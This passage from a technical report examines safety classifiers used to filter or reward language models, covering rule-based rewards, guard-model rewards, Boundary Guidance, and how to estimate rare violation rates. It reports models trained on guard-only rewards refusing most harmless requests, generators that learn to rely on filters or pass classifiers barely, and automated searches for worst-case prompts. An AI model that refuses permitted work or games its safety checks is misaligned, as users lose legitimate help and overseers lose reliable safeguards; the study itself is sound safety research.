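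Dang and colleagues take an intermediate approach for rules that a machine with a fixed number of states can check. They train a small hidden Markov model to imitate the language model, and combine it with the rule to estimate how likely each next token is to lead to a valid text. They generate many texts in parallel, repeatedly copying the promising ones and dropping the others. The distribution of these texts approaches g as their number grows. The same hidden Markov model works with any rule of this type, whereas GUARD trains the generator towards one filter. However, a machine with a fixed number of states cannot represent a neural classifier's classification of a whole story.

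### When the filter is worth keeping

Kim and colleagues recommend running the loop without training if the base generator usually passes the filter. On the "amazing" task, training used 800,000 samples and saved about 433 samples per text, so it reduced the total number of samples only after roughly 1,850 texts, not counting the compute for the training updates. Redwood's injury loop needed only 2 to 2.5 tries per completion, so even a perfect generator would save at most 1.5 samples each time. Offsetting 800,000 training samples would then take more than 530,000 completions, which a popular service would reach quickly but a research project might not.

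After training the generator, a developer has to decide whether to keep checking its outputs. Redwood's classifier had about a ninth as many parameters as its generator, so suppose a check takes a ninth as much compute as writing a completion. If 99.9% of completions pass, the filter adds about 11% to the compute for each output and stops one violation per 1,000 completions. Stopping each violation therefore takes as much compute as writing about 112 completions. At a violation rate of one in 100,000, it takes as much as writing about 11,000. That may be too much to stop a slightly too violent children's story, but it is very little to stop instructions that could help someone build a weapon. Adding the classifier to the generator as an extra head, as Redwood proposed, would further reduce the compute needed for each check.

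Besides requiring extra computation, the filter has to see the whole output before it can accept it, so a chat service can't show a reply word by word as the model writes it. A company that publishes its model for others to run can't make them use the filter. In these cases the trained generator has to be safe enough by itself.

Keeping the filter also makes it easier to change the rules. If the developer finds that the classifier misses some kind of injury and replaces the classifier, the loop enforces the new standard immediately, while a generator without a filter needs more training. If the new filter rejects everything the old one did and more, the old training remains useful, because a generator that produced the previously accepted outputs in the right proportions still does so for the ones that pass. It will need more tries, and the developer can use the drop in its acceptance rate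 to estimate how many tries retraining would save.

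## Safety classifiers as rewards for chat models: rule-based rewards and Boundary Guidance

A chat model can pass a safety filter after any prompt by refusing. "I can't help with that" is the chat equivalent of "He looked out of the window", and most chat models already produce it fairly often.

Filtering alone doesn't cause needless refusals. Suppose a model answers a harmless question 95% of the time and refuses 5% of the time. If the filter accepts every reply, the filtered distribution has the same 5%. On a harmful request, suppose the model complies 60% of the time, refuses 30% of the time and offers harmless advice 10% of the time. The filter removes the compliant replies, leaving 75% refusals and 25% advice. But a generator that refuses everything also has a violation rate of zero, so training for acceptance alone doesn't favor harmless answers over refusals. Developers who used a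 safety classifier as a reward therefore had to decide what else to reward.

### How rule-based rewards work

OpenAI has used a method called rule-based rewards since it launched GPT-4 in 2023, according to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. The details are in a paper by Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Their reward depends on what the right reply to a prompt would be, and not only on whether the reply is safe. For their experiments they sorted requests into three groups:

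- Requests such as asking for criminal advice call for a hard refusal, meaning a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help.
- Users who want to harm themselves should get a soft refusal, which also acknowledges how they feel.
- Everything else calls for an answer, including harmless requests that touch on a sensitive subject, such as classifying a hateful text.

The team then broke the ideal reply for each group into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". A separate language model, the grader, takes the prompt and reply and outputs a probability of "yes" for each proposition. The method uses these probabilities directly, so a half-apologetic reply can earn partial credit. It also multiplies some of them to estimate how likely a reply is to belong to a broader class, such as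 "ideal" or "disallowed". This gives 18 to 23 numbers per reply, depending on the group.

The total reward for a reply y to a prompt x is

R(x, y) = R_help(x, y) + Σ w_i φ_i(x, y),

where R_help is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, φ_i are the grader's numbers, and w_i are weights.

To choose the weights, the team had a model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that called for a refusal, these might be one perfect refusal, two flawed ones (judgmental, say, or illogical) and one reply with the forbidden content. The policies determine how these should rank. The team fitted the weights by minimising the average of

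max(0, 1 + R(worse reply) − R(better reply)),

which is zero when every better reply scores at least one point more than every worse one. If the helpfulness model prefers instructions for a burglary to a refusal by two points, the rules have to favour the refusal by at least three. With so few weights, the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

People labelled only 518 replies, which the team used to refine the wording of the grader's questions. The grader's accuracy depended heavily on its size, with the largest judging 93.6% of propositions correctly and the smallest 43.8%.

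Training on this reward targets a different distribution from the filtered distribution g. The filter would keep curt and kind refusals in their original proportions, whereas the rules give kind refusals a higher reward and the helpfulness score rewards better answers. These differences improve a chat product, but they also mean that nobody can check the result by comparing it with a filtered version of the base generator.

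### Why the rules stayed out of the reward model

Earlier methods turned written rules into labelled comparisons between replies and trained a reward model on those comparisons. Mu and colleagues call this distilling the rules into the reward model, a different use of the word from distilling a filtered generator. They skipped this distillation because a reward model learns only what the comparisons cover.

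For the team's own baseline, experienced annotators followed detailed instructions to rate replies to the same kinds of prompts, and the team added these ratings to the reward model's training data. The first chat model trained this way got a perfect score for safety but refused every harmless request in the evaluation.

Only a third of the harmless prompts came with a refusal that annotators had marked as bad, so the training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. This led the reward model to score needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, even though safety data made up only 1% of its training data. Adding a bad refusal to every harmless prompt fixed the problem, and Mu and colleagues used the corrected model in all their comparisons.

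Developers who anticipate this problem can avoid it when they build the training data. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia used a safety classifier to help build pairs of replies for a reward model. On safe prompts, the preferred reply was a safe answer and the rejected one was a refusal. OpenAI's first dataset had too few examples of this sort. Direct rules still have a practical advantage, because a developer can correct a mistake in a rule without collecting new ratings.

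### What the rules achieved

Researchers at OpenAI judged replies without knowing which model had written them. They also tested the models on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, to check the replies.

| Training | Free of unsafe content (people) | Harmless requests not refused (people) | Safe on WildChat (Llama Guard 2) |
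|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% |
| Helpfulness and human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 98.8% |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% |

Mu and colleagues summarise the first two columns with an F1 score, which is high only if both figures are high. The model trained with the rules scored 97.1, the one trained only for helpfulness 95.8, and the one trained on human safety data 91.7. On this measure, human safety data made the model worse than no safety training.

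That ranking depends on treating a needless refusal as about as bad as an unsafe reply. On WildChat, Llama Guard 2 judged 4.8% of replies unsafe after training with the rules and 1.2% after training with human data. The rules are the better choice for a product that has another safeguard or where a typical violation does little harm, but they would be a poor choice for a generator that must handle requests about weapons safely on its own.

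Some other experiments, on a smaller chat model, help explain why the rules didn't lead to blanket refusals. When the team dropped the helpfulness score on safety-related prompts and used only the rules, needless refusals rose only slightly, since the rules themselves penalise refusing a harmless request. Smaller graders led to more needless refusals, and the team suggests that these graders mainly encouraged refusing. A higher ratio of harmful to harmless prompts produced a safer model that refused more.

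### When a guard model is the only reward

Classifiers that check the prompts and replies of chat models are often called guard models. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team trained a small chat model, Qwen3-4B, using verdicts from the team's own guard model as the reward. In the first version of this reward, a reply received 1 if the guard model classified both the written reasoning and the final answer as safe, and 0 otherwise. All the training prompts were harmful requests, some disguised.

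A second version added a helpfulness model. A reply normally earned its helpfulness score, but at most −5 if it was a refusal and at most −10 if the guard model judged it unsafe. To avoid grading the generator with the same guard model that had trained it, the team used two other judges, a large language model (Qwen3-235B) and a guard model called WildGuard. These are the results when the model answered without writing out its reasoning first:

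| Reward | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Guard model only | 99.7% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Guard model and helpfulness | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The test set had 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones, so refusing is the right reply to most of them. A model that refused every harmful request and no harmless ones would have a refusal rate of 90.5%. If the reported refusal rate covers the whole set, the model trained on the guard alone must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless requests, or 64%.

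The filtered generator would have refused much less often. Before training, 12.9% of replies were refusals and WildGuard accepted 64.7% of all replies. If refusals always pass, filtering would raise their share to about 12.9/64.7, or 20%. With the stricter judge it would be 27%. These estimates are rough because they treat all prompts as alike, but both are far below 96.6%. So the guard-only reward produced a generator that almost never violates the filter but is a poor copy of the filtered process. This is the same failure as the repeated window sentence. Ordinary capability tests wouldn't have revealed it, because the scores for mathematics and coding hardly changed.

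The combined reward instead made the model refuse too rarely, because it penalised every refusal, including refusals of harmful requests. The highest-scoring reply to a harmful request was therefore a safe one that wasn't a refusal. Refusals fell to 5.3%, below the level before training. Of the two judges, WildGuard rated 1.9% of the replies unsafe and Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% unsafe.

### Rewarding answers to harmless requests

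A more direct remedy is to use a different reward for each kind of prompt. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) trained two chat models using Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that a statement is true. On harmful prompts, which made up 40% of the training set, the reward was one minus the probability that the reply helps someone cause harm. On other prompts it was one minus the probability that the reply is a refusal, and some runs added a score for helpfulness. In runs with the helpfulness score, the share of harmful requests that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B on the standard HarmBench test fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3%.

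This works only if someone has sorted the prompts, and even then it doesn't guarantee a balance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar reward, which the AI company Reflection used to train its open-weight model Beam. A judge passed replies that refused or redirected harmful requests and replies that answered harmless ones. During reinforcement learning, the safety-trained model's success on harmful requests rose by 8.3% relative to its starting level, but its compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%. Reflection had seen the same pattern in earlier versions.

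Reflection doesn't say why compliance fell, but one likely reason is that its training data had five harmful requests for every harmless one. If the requests count equally, refusing one percentage point more of the harmful requests raises the average reward as long as compliance on the harmless ones falls by less than five points. Rewarding both refusal of harmful requests and compliance with harmless ones can therefore still train the generator to refuse too much.

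A later stage merged the safety-trained model with one trained for other skills, which reversed most of the loss in compliance with harmless requests. Compliance rose by 9.9%, and success on harmful requests fell by 4.4%. If each change is relative to the previous stage, the overall effect was a gain of about 3.5% on harmful requests and a loss of about 1.6% on harmless ones. In early versions, using a model with 501 billion parameters instead of 100 billion nearly halved needless refusals but made refusals of harmful requests slightly less reliable.

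*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) attributes over-refusal partly to giving the reasoning and the answer the same reward, as the Qwen team did. A model that loses reward for thinking about a dangerous interpretation learns to stop thinking and refuse. The paper uses competing rewards instead, so that the model can reason through a risky request, look for a harmless reading and still give a safe answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way had the best balance of safety and refusals among the open models of similar size in the comparison.

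### The argument for Boundary Guidance

Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, raise a different objection to rewarding a generator for passing its filter. They argue that this training pushes outputs just far enough to pass, which leaves them near the classifier's threshold. Classifiers are least reliable there, so the filter would let through more harmful outputs and block more harmless ones. Their alternative, Boundary Guidance, rewards outputs for being far from the threshold on either side.

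They write t for the classifier's score, where a higher t means an output is more likely to be unsafe, and the filter rejects everything with t of at least 0.5. Their theorem concerns the value of the whole system, generator and filter together. It makes three assumptions:

1. Showing an output never becomes more valuable as t rises.
2. Rejecting an output never becomes less valuable as t rises.
3. At the threshold, showing and rejecting are equally valuable.

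Then the system's value is lowest at the threshold and never falls as the score t moves away from it in either direction. Below the threshold, showing is worth at least as much as at the threshold and rejecting is worth no more, so showing is the better choice and its value never decreases as t falls. Above the threshold, the same argument applies to rejecting.

For example, suppose showing a safe reply is worth 1, showing an unsafe one is worth −1, and rejecting a reply is worth 0. If t is an accurate probability that the reply is unsafe, showing it is worth (1 − t) − t = 1 − 2t on average. The system's value is then 0.9 at t = 0.05, 0.1 at t = 0.45, and 0 from t = 0.5 upwards.

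The reward they derive from this is

R = u + |t − 0.5|,

where u is the score from an ordinary reward model. Without u, an output with t = 0.05 and one with t = 0.95 both earn 0.45. The theorem doesn't justify treating them as equals. It allows the value to stay flat above the threshold, as it does in the example, where the first output is worth 0.9 and the second nothing. A user whose reply the filter has blocked sees the same refusal whether the hidden text was borderline or appalling.

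The term u is meant to add the missing preference for useful replies, but it may not distinguish safe replies from harmful ones. Mu and colleagues found that their helpfulness model gave similar scores to perfect refusals and forbidden content.

The theorem also assumes a fixed generator. Its assumptions are about the average value of outputs with a given score, and training changes which outputs the generator produces at that score. If 5% of outputs with t = 0.05 are unsafe before training, the share may be different afterwards.

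Some of a classifier's errors lie far from its threshold. Before any training, Lee and colleagues tested Jev on 267 replies that people had labelled harmful, and it passed 30 of them with high confidence. Llama Guard 3, a successor to the guard model that Ball and Haupt used, confidently missed a similar share. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method could make the generator produce more of whatever the classifier gets confidently wrong.

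### Does training for acceptance crowd the threshold?

The filtered distribution keeps accepted outputs in their original proportions, so it doesn't favour outputs near the threshold. The optimum for a pass/fail reward with a KL penalty also keeps these proportions. If the reward is instead the classifier's score, training favours the safest-looking outputs and moves the generator away from the threshold.

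Suppose a generator's replies to some prompt fall into three groups, with scores of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.95. The table compares the filtered distribution with the optimum for Boundary Guidance when the objective includes only the classifier term and a KL penalty with β = 0.1.

| Replies | Base generator | Filtered distribution | Boundary Guidance, no filter | Boundary Guidance and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
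| Clearly safe, t = 0.05 | 60% | 75% | 74.7% | 99.4% |
| Borderline, t = 0.45 | 20% | 25% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Clearly unsafe, t = 0.95 | 20% | 0% | 24.9% | 0% |
| Unsafe in fact, if scores are accurate | 31% | 15% | 28% | 5% |

Filtering raises the share of borderline replies from 20% to 25% of the output, but it raises the share of clearly safe replies by the same factor, so the ratio between the two doesn't change.

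On hard prompts, most of the replies that pass a filter can be borderline, even though the filter doesn't favour them. If 1% of a generator's replies are clearly safe, 9% are borderline and 90% are clearly unsafe, removing the clearly unsafe ones leaves a set that is 90% borderline. This weakness is why Redwood Research distrusted a completion that passed only after 99 others had failed. It affects the filtered generator just as much as a model trained to copy it, so training doesn't cause it.

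Training may not reach the optimum. A generator might learn to tone down a harmful reply until it barely passes, because that is a smaller change than writing something else. Ball and Haupt compare the classifier scores of untrained generators with those of generators trained by Boundary Guidance, so their results don't show what scores a generator trained only to avoid rejection would get. The Qwen team's guard-only experiment is closer to a test of this. Its generator nearly always refused instead of toning down harmful replies, and refusals are among the easiest replies for a guard model to recognise as safe.

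The table supports part of the case for Boundary Guidance. If the scores are accurate, Boundary Guidance with a filter cuts unsafe replies from 15% to 5%, because the borderline replies disappear. However, a stricter threshold would do the same. Rejecting everything with a score above 0.1 leaves only the clearly safe replies, and a generator distilled from that filter would hardly ever write the clearly unsafe ones either. Redwood took this approach, with a threshold of around 0.2%.

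### The experiments

Ball and Haupt used GRPO to train four chat models: three sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters) and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Llama Guard 2 supplied the score t. The 7,880 training prompts included 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. They limited replies to 96 tokens.

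The filter stayed on during evaluation for both the trained and untrained generators. GPT-4.1 rated each reply that passed the filter for helpfulness, from 1 to 4, and for harmfulness, from 0 to 3. A rejected reply automatically received the lowest score on both scales.

Ball and Haupt also tried a prompt-aware reward, which used a second classifier to judge the prompt. If the prompt seemed unsafe, the generator received a higher reward for replies that looked more unsafe, on the theory that the filter would catch them easily. If the prompt seemed safe, the generator received a higher reward for replies that looked safer.

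| Generator | Harmfulness before | After Boundary Guidance | After prompt-aware reward | Helpfulness change, Boundary Guidance | Helpfulness change, prompt-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.27 | +0.13 | −0.25 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.29 | +0.03 | −0.24 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.16 | +0.03 | −0.22 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.27 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

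Boundary Guidance reduced harmfulness in all four models and barely changed average helpfulness in the three larger ones. The 7B model became slightly more helpful on ordinary instructions and less helpful on harmful questions, which is what a developer would want. The smallest model became less helpful on ordinary instructions, even though its average helpfulness rose.

These results come from one training run per setting, and they depend on which model is the judge. Ball and Haupt also had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the models trained without u. As with GPT-4.1, its ratings showed lower harmfulness in all four models, but they also showed lower helpfulness in the three smaller ones. For the 7B model, helpfulness rose by 0.03 in GPT-4.1's ratings and fell by 0.24 in Gemini's.

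When the models were trained without u, the classifier alone was enough for the three larger ones, which did about as well as before on GPT-4.1's ratings. The 0.5B model ended up refusing nearly everything, and its helpfulness fell from 2.13 to 1.40 on a scale where an outright refusal scores 1. Ball and Haupt suggest that it was too small to optimise the reward in any other way.

The larger models' results look better than those of the Qwen team, whose 4B model also collapsed when a guard model was the only reward. The prompts may explain the difference. The Qwen team trained only on harmful requests, while Ball and Haupt included thousands of ordinary instructions. The untrained models' replies to those instructions were already far from the threshold 99 to 100% of the time, so refusing them could add almost nothing to the reward.

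Training with a weaker guard model again made the chat model less helpful. With ShieldGemma-2B in place of Llama Guard 2, training reduced the 7B model's harmfulness from 0.46 to 0.11 but also reduced its helpfulness from 2.99 to 2.10. With a guard model of only 125 million parameters, harmfulness fell from 0.50 to 0.14 and helpfulness from 3.02 to 2.71. The starting figures differ because each guard model was also the filter during evaluation, and the weaker ones let more harmful responses through.

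### A generator that needs its filter

Since the classifier term rewards clearly unsafe text as much as clearly safe text, a low harmfulness score measured with the filter on is weak evidence that the generator is safe without it. In the table of three replies, Boundary Guidance raises the violation rate from 20% to almost 25%. Without the filter, 28% of replies would be unsafe, only slightly below the 31% before training. Boundary Guidance therefore can't replace the filter, and only prepares a generator for use with the filter on.

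The published scores can't show how far the real generators moved in each direction. For the 7B model, the share of replies to jailbreaks with scores below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 87% to 97%, but this figure combines both ends. The evaluation doesn't separate them either, since a polite refusal and a blocked set of bomb instructions both receive the lowest harmfulness score. Reporting the acceptance rate before and after training would show the movement in each direction.

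The prompt-aware reward can make a generator rely too much on its filter. The number of replies that the filter rejected rose from 33 to 305 for the 14B model and from 88 to 360 for the 7B model. This increase was intended, but the filter still missed some harmful replies, including one that offered tips for cheating on a maths exam. Harmfulness rose in three of the four models even with the filter on.

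The method is therefore a poor fit for open-weight models such as Beam, which anyone can run without a filter. Replacing the classifier is risky even for a company that keeps its filter on, because the generator may write openly harmful text that only the old classifier reliably recognised. Ball and Haupt leave the effect of changing the classifier to future work.

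## Checking a distilled generator: against people and against the classifier

Redwood Research never had a distilled generator to test, but it did test the filtered generator that such a model would have copied. That test shows how expensive human checking becomes when failures are rare. People read 100,033 completions that the base generator had written for random story prompts. Two people labelled each one, and a third settled the 391 disagreements. They found injuries in 2,447 completions, and each of the four classifiers had accepted two or three of those. From these few misses, Ziegler and colleagues estimated how often each filtered generator would describe an injury:

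| Classifier's training data | Injuries missed | Failures per 100,000 filtered completions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 2 | 3.0 | 0 to 7.0 |
| With adversarial texts written by people | 3 | 4.9 | 0 to 10.0 |
| With paraphrases of those texts as well | 2 | 3.4 | 0 to 8.0 |
| With tool-assisted rewrites as well | 2 | 2.2 | 0 to 5.6 |

The test can't rank the classifiers, because distinguishing a rate of 3.0 from 2.2 with reasonable confidence would take more than six million labelled completions per classifier.

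At this level the result also depends on the labels. The 391 disagreements are few among 100,000 completions, but they equal 16% of the number of injuries. The labellers also had no "Unsure" option, because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied them. The four classifiers missed four different completions between them, only one of which the researchers considered clearly injurious. All four classifiers accepted a remark about "remembering your past life in this life", which implies that somebody once died.

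### Why the prompts need weights

The share of accepted test-set completions in which people found an injury is a biased estimate of how often the filtered generator's output contains one. The test set has one random completion per prompt, and the classifier rejects most of the completions for prompts that often lead to injuries. The filtered generator resamples on those prompts until a completion passes, so they make up a larger share of its output than of the accepted completions in the test set.

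Suppose 90% of prompts are easy, with an acceptance rate of 0.8 and no injuries among the accepted completions. The other 10% are hard, with an acceptance rate of 0.1, and one in 1,000 of their accepted completions contains an injury. The filtered generator returns a completion for every prompt, so its failure rate is 0.1 × 0.001, or 10 in 100,000. But hard prompts supply only 0.01 of the 0.73 completions accepted per prompt in the test set. The plain share of accepted completions that contain an injury is therefore 1.4 in 100,000, about a seventh of the true rate.

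Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by giving each prompt x the weight w(x) = 1/Z(x), where Z(x) is its acceptance rate. With c(x, y) equal to 1 if people found an injury and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

F = Σ w(x) c(x, y) / Σ w(x).

Both sums should include only accepted completions, a restriction missing from the published formula. Applied to the whole test set, the formula would also count the injuries that the classifier caught, and the result would be above 2%. In the example, accepted completions get a weight of 10 for hard prompts and 1.25 for easy prompts, which gives the correct rate of 10 in 100,000.

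The correction changed little in the real test, raising the first classifier's share from about 2.8 in 100,000 to 3.0. But with only two misses, this could be luck. The weights ranged from 1 to 100 and add up to roughly the number of prompts, so a single missed injury on a prompt with a weight of 100 would have raised the estimate from 3 in 100,000 to about 103. The team computed its intervals by resampling the prompts it had, which can't account for a kind of failure that none of them produced. Ziegler and colleagues therefore warn that the intervals probably understate the true uncertainty.

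To estimate the weights, the team generated 100 further completions for each of about 97,600 prompts and ran all four classifiers on them. This took some 39 million classifier checks, compared with roughly 200,000 human labels.

### What it costs to rule out rare failures

Classifier checks are much cheaper than human labels, so Buck Shlegeris, who wrote Redwood Research's 2021 description of the project, expected the distillation step to be "much easier" to assess than the filter. The cost difference is large enough that a developer can test some claims only with the classifier.

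If a generator fails at rate v, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent samples is (1 − v)^n, or about e^(−nv). This falls to 5% when nv = 3. So if n samples contain no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

In 2022 Redwood Research put the cost of labelling 30,000 examples at about $10,000, or 33 cents each. The cost of a classifier check has to be estimated from the amount of computation. The injury classifier has 304 million parameters and reads at most 256 tokens, so at two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, a check takes at most 1.6 × 10¹¹ operations. A data-centre chip that does 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish 3 million checks in about 80 minutes, for around $4 at $3 an hour. Generating the completions takes nine times as many operations, and would add about $105 if the chip works at a third of that speed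 when it generates text.

| Failure rate to rule out | Samples without a failure | Human labels | Generating and classifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $10,000 | $1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $100,000 | $11 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $1 million | $110 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $1 billion | $110,000 |

The machine check would remain much cheaper than human labels even if these estimates were off by a factor of several. With a generator 100 times as large, the machine check for a rate of one in a million would cost about $11,000, around a hundredth of the price of the labels. However, the machine check measures only agreement with the classifier, which may be wrong about the new outputs.

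To have a 90% chance of passing a test that allows no violations in 3 million samples, a generator needs a true violation rate no higher than about one in 28 million. A first attempt at distillation will probably produce many violations, in which case the developer can measure the rate. At a violation rate of 0.1%, 100,000 samples contain about 100 violations, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20% for $4.

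Checking a distilled generator against the classifier also lets a developer use every available trick to find violations, because the classifier's verdict defines them. The search for the classifier's own mistakes is more limited. Human checkers can save labels by concentrating on completions that the classifier only just accepted, where a calibrated classifier makes most of its mistakes. But Redwood pointed out in 2021 that any further trick for finding the classifier's mistakes could also be built into the classifier, after which the trick would stop finding new ones.

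### Choosing the prompts

A violation rate is an average over a set of prompts, so it depends heavily on which prompts are chosen. In 2021 Redwood estimated that fewer than 1% of random fan-fiction excerpts were at all likely to lead to an injury. If 1% of prompts are risky, a run with no violations on 3 million random prompts includes only 30,000 risky ones, and for those it rules out only rates above one in 10,000. The run therefore gives much weaker assurance to a writer who uses the generator mainly for fight scenes.

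The developer should therefore group the prompts and test each group separately. Grouping them by the base generator's acceptance rate is convenient, because the developer can estimate that rate with the classifier instead of human labels. A million clean samples from each of three groups would show that every group's failure rate is below 3 in a million. The failure rate in real use is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by how often each group's prompts occur.

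The prompts must also be new to the generator, and the test should use one output from each of many prompts instead of many outputs from a few. Suppose the generator always violates the filter on one prompt in 100,000 and never on the others. Testing one output from each of 3 million different prompts would find about 30 violations. Testing 100 outputs from each of 30,000 prompts also gives 3 million samples, but it has a 74% chance of finding no violations. The 3/n rule assumes independent samples, so it doesn't apply to the second test, where all the outputs from a given prompt pass or fail together.

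Sampling one output per prompt gives a good estimate of the average across prompts but little information about any particular prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, an automatic judge found harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. Tests should also use the same sampling settings that users will get, since changing the settings changes the output distribution.

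### Searching for the worst prompts

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the topic. In the same paper, another language model reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% when the question asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread".

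An automatic search can exploit this sensitivity. The developer starts with the prompts whose completions scored worst, has a language model reword them, samples completions for the new versions, keeps the prompts with the worst scores, and repeats. The classifier's score is more useful here than its verdict because the score shows progress before any output fails.

Such a search shows that bad prompts exist but not how common they are. Redwood had a similar problem when it compared two ways to find the classifier's mistakes. Contractors with software tools found one every 13 minutes, at a cost of about $8, while finding one by random sampling would have cost about $10,000. A commenter objected that people deliberately looking for failures without the tools would also beat random sampling. In a follow-up comparison, the tools only doubled the contractors' speed on the weaker examples they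 were finding. The contractors could also write the completions themselves, including ones the generator would almost never produce. In a search for a distilled generator's violations, the generator has to write the completion.

Violation rates measured on many prompts can be used to forecast the rates on new ones. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a violation rate of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. For example, if one prompt in 10,000 has a violation rate above 1%, the chance of getting at least one such prompt is 9.5% among 1,000 new prompts and almost 100% among 100,000. *Estimating Tail Risks* reports accurate forecasts of this kind from 30% of its 7,725 reworded requests to the other 70%. However, the split was random, so most of the original requests had reworded versions in both parts. Forecasts for unfamiliar kinds of prompt would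 probably be less accurate.

### Testing more than once

Developers usually test a version, find violations, train further and test again, and each new version is another chance for a generator to pass by luck. With 3 million samples per test, a generator whose true violation rate is one in a million has a 5% chance of showing no violations. If a developer tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

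To keep the overall chance of a false pass at 5% across m tests, the developer limits the chance for each test to 0.05/m, which requires ln(20m)/v samples instead of 3/v. For 20 tests, this is 6 million samples each, only twice as many. The developer also needs new prompts for each test. If training has used the prompts that failed, a clean result on them shows only that the generator has learned those prompts, so the developer should keep a final set unused until the end.

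### Estimating closeness from log-probabilities

A low violation rate is compatible with having lost most of what the filtered generator would write. To find out, the developer has to compare the distilled generator π with the filtered distribution g. For any accepted output,

log [g(y)/π(y)] = log a(y) − log π(y) − log Z.

The average of this quantity over outputs of the filtered generator is the forward KL. Each model can compute the probability of a finished text in one pass, with the same temperature and other settings as for sampling. The only term left to compute is −log Z, which differs for every prompt.

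The filtering loop supplies this term as well. If it takes T tries to get an accepted output, compute

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T − 1),

or zero if the first try passes. The loop needs more than k tries with probability (1 − Z)^k, so the average of this sum is (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)²/2 + (1 − Z)³/3 + …, which is exactly −log Z. One run of the loop per prompt is therefore enough for an unbiased estimate of the forward KL over all prompts, except for a slight error if the loop has a cap on tries.

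Partway through reinforcement learning, for example, the two-token generator gave "B ok" the right probability but gave "A ok" only about a seventh of the right probability. For "B ok", log a − log π is −0.60 and −log Z is 0.60, so they sum to zero. For "A ok", the two terms are 1.38 and 0.60, which sum to 1.98. Since "A ok" makes up 9% of the filtered outputs, the average over the filtered outputs is 0.18 nats.

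For each prompt, the developer can then measure the distilled generator's acceptance rate P and subtract −log P. By the decomposition used for GUARD, the remainder is the distortion among accepted outputs.

### Finding lost outputs

The result of the check depends on which generator the samples come from. For example, a distilled generator might write "B ok" almost every time and "A ok" once in a billion. "B ok" is acceptable, and its probability is only 10% higher than under the filtered generator g, so the reverse KL, which averages over the distilled generator's own samples, is about 0.1 nats. The forward KL, which averages over samples from g, is 1.6 nats, because 9% of those samples are "A ok" and the log-ratio on each is about 18 nats.

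*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal et al., 2026) demonstrates the problem with a toy distribution in which a model concentrates on one side of the region it should cover. Most batches of the model's samples contained nothing from the other side. Estimates of the chi-square divergence, which depends heavily on these rarely sampled outputs, were therefore far too low. Estimates of reverse KL were close to the true value, but only because reverse KL gives the rarely sampled side so little weight.

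Reverse KL is still a useful warning of concentration, and it takes little compute. Yang and colleagues estimate reverse KL to the base generator using both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, not just for the sampled token. This estimate has the same average, and each sample contributes more information. If a distilled generator almost never violates the filter, subtracting −log Z from its reverse KL to the base generator gives nearly its reverse KL to g.

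A developer can also detect the total loss on a prompt by estimating Z twice. The first estimate, which DPG uses, is the average of a(y)b(y)/π(y) over the distilled generator's samples, and it is correct only if π covers everything that g does. The second comes from sampling the base generator directly. For the generator that writes almost only "B ok", the first estimate will in practice be 0.50, while the second will be 0.55. The gap shows that 9% of g is missing, but not which outputs are missing.

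Sampling from the filtered generator detects lost outputs more efficiently than comparing two estimates of Z, and it identifies them. Suppose a distilled generator has lost outputs that make up 1% of g, on a prompt with Z = 0.7. Comparing the two estimates takes about 17,000 samples from the base generator to detect the loss. Collecting 300 filtered outputs takes about 430 samples and gives a 95% chance of including at least one lost output, which will stand out because its probability under π is very low. The developer can then read the outputs with the highest log-ratios and see whether they have something in common, such as humour or unhappy endings.

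### A blind comparison of quality

Log-probabilities can't show whether readers would notice or mind the differences, so people should also compare the outputs. For each prompt, a reader sees one completion from the distilled generator and one from the filtered generator, in random order and without labels, and picks the better one.

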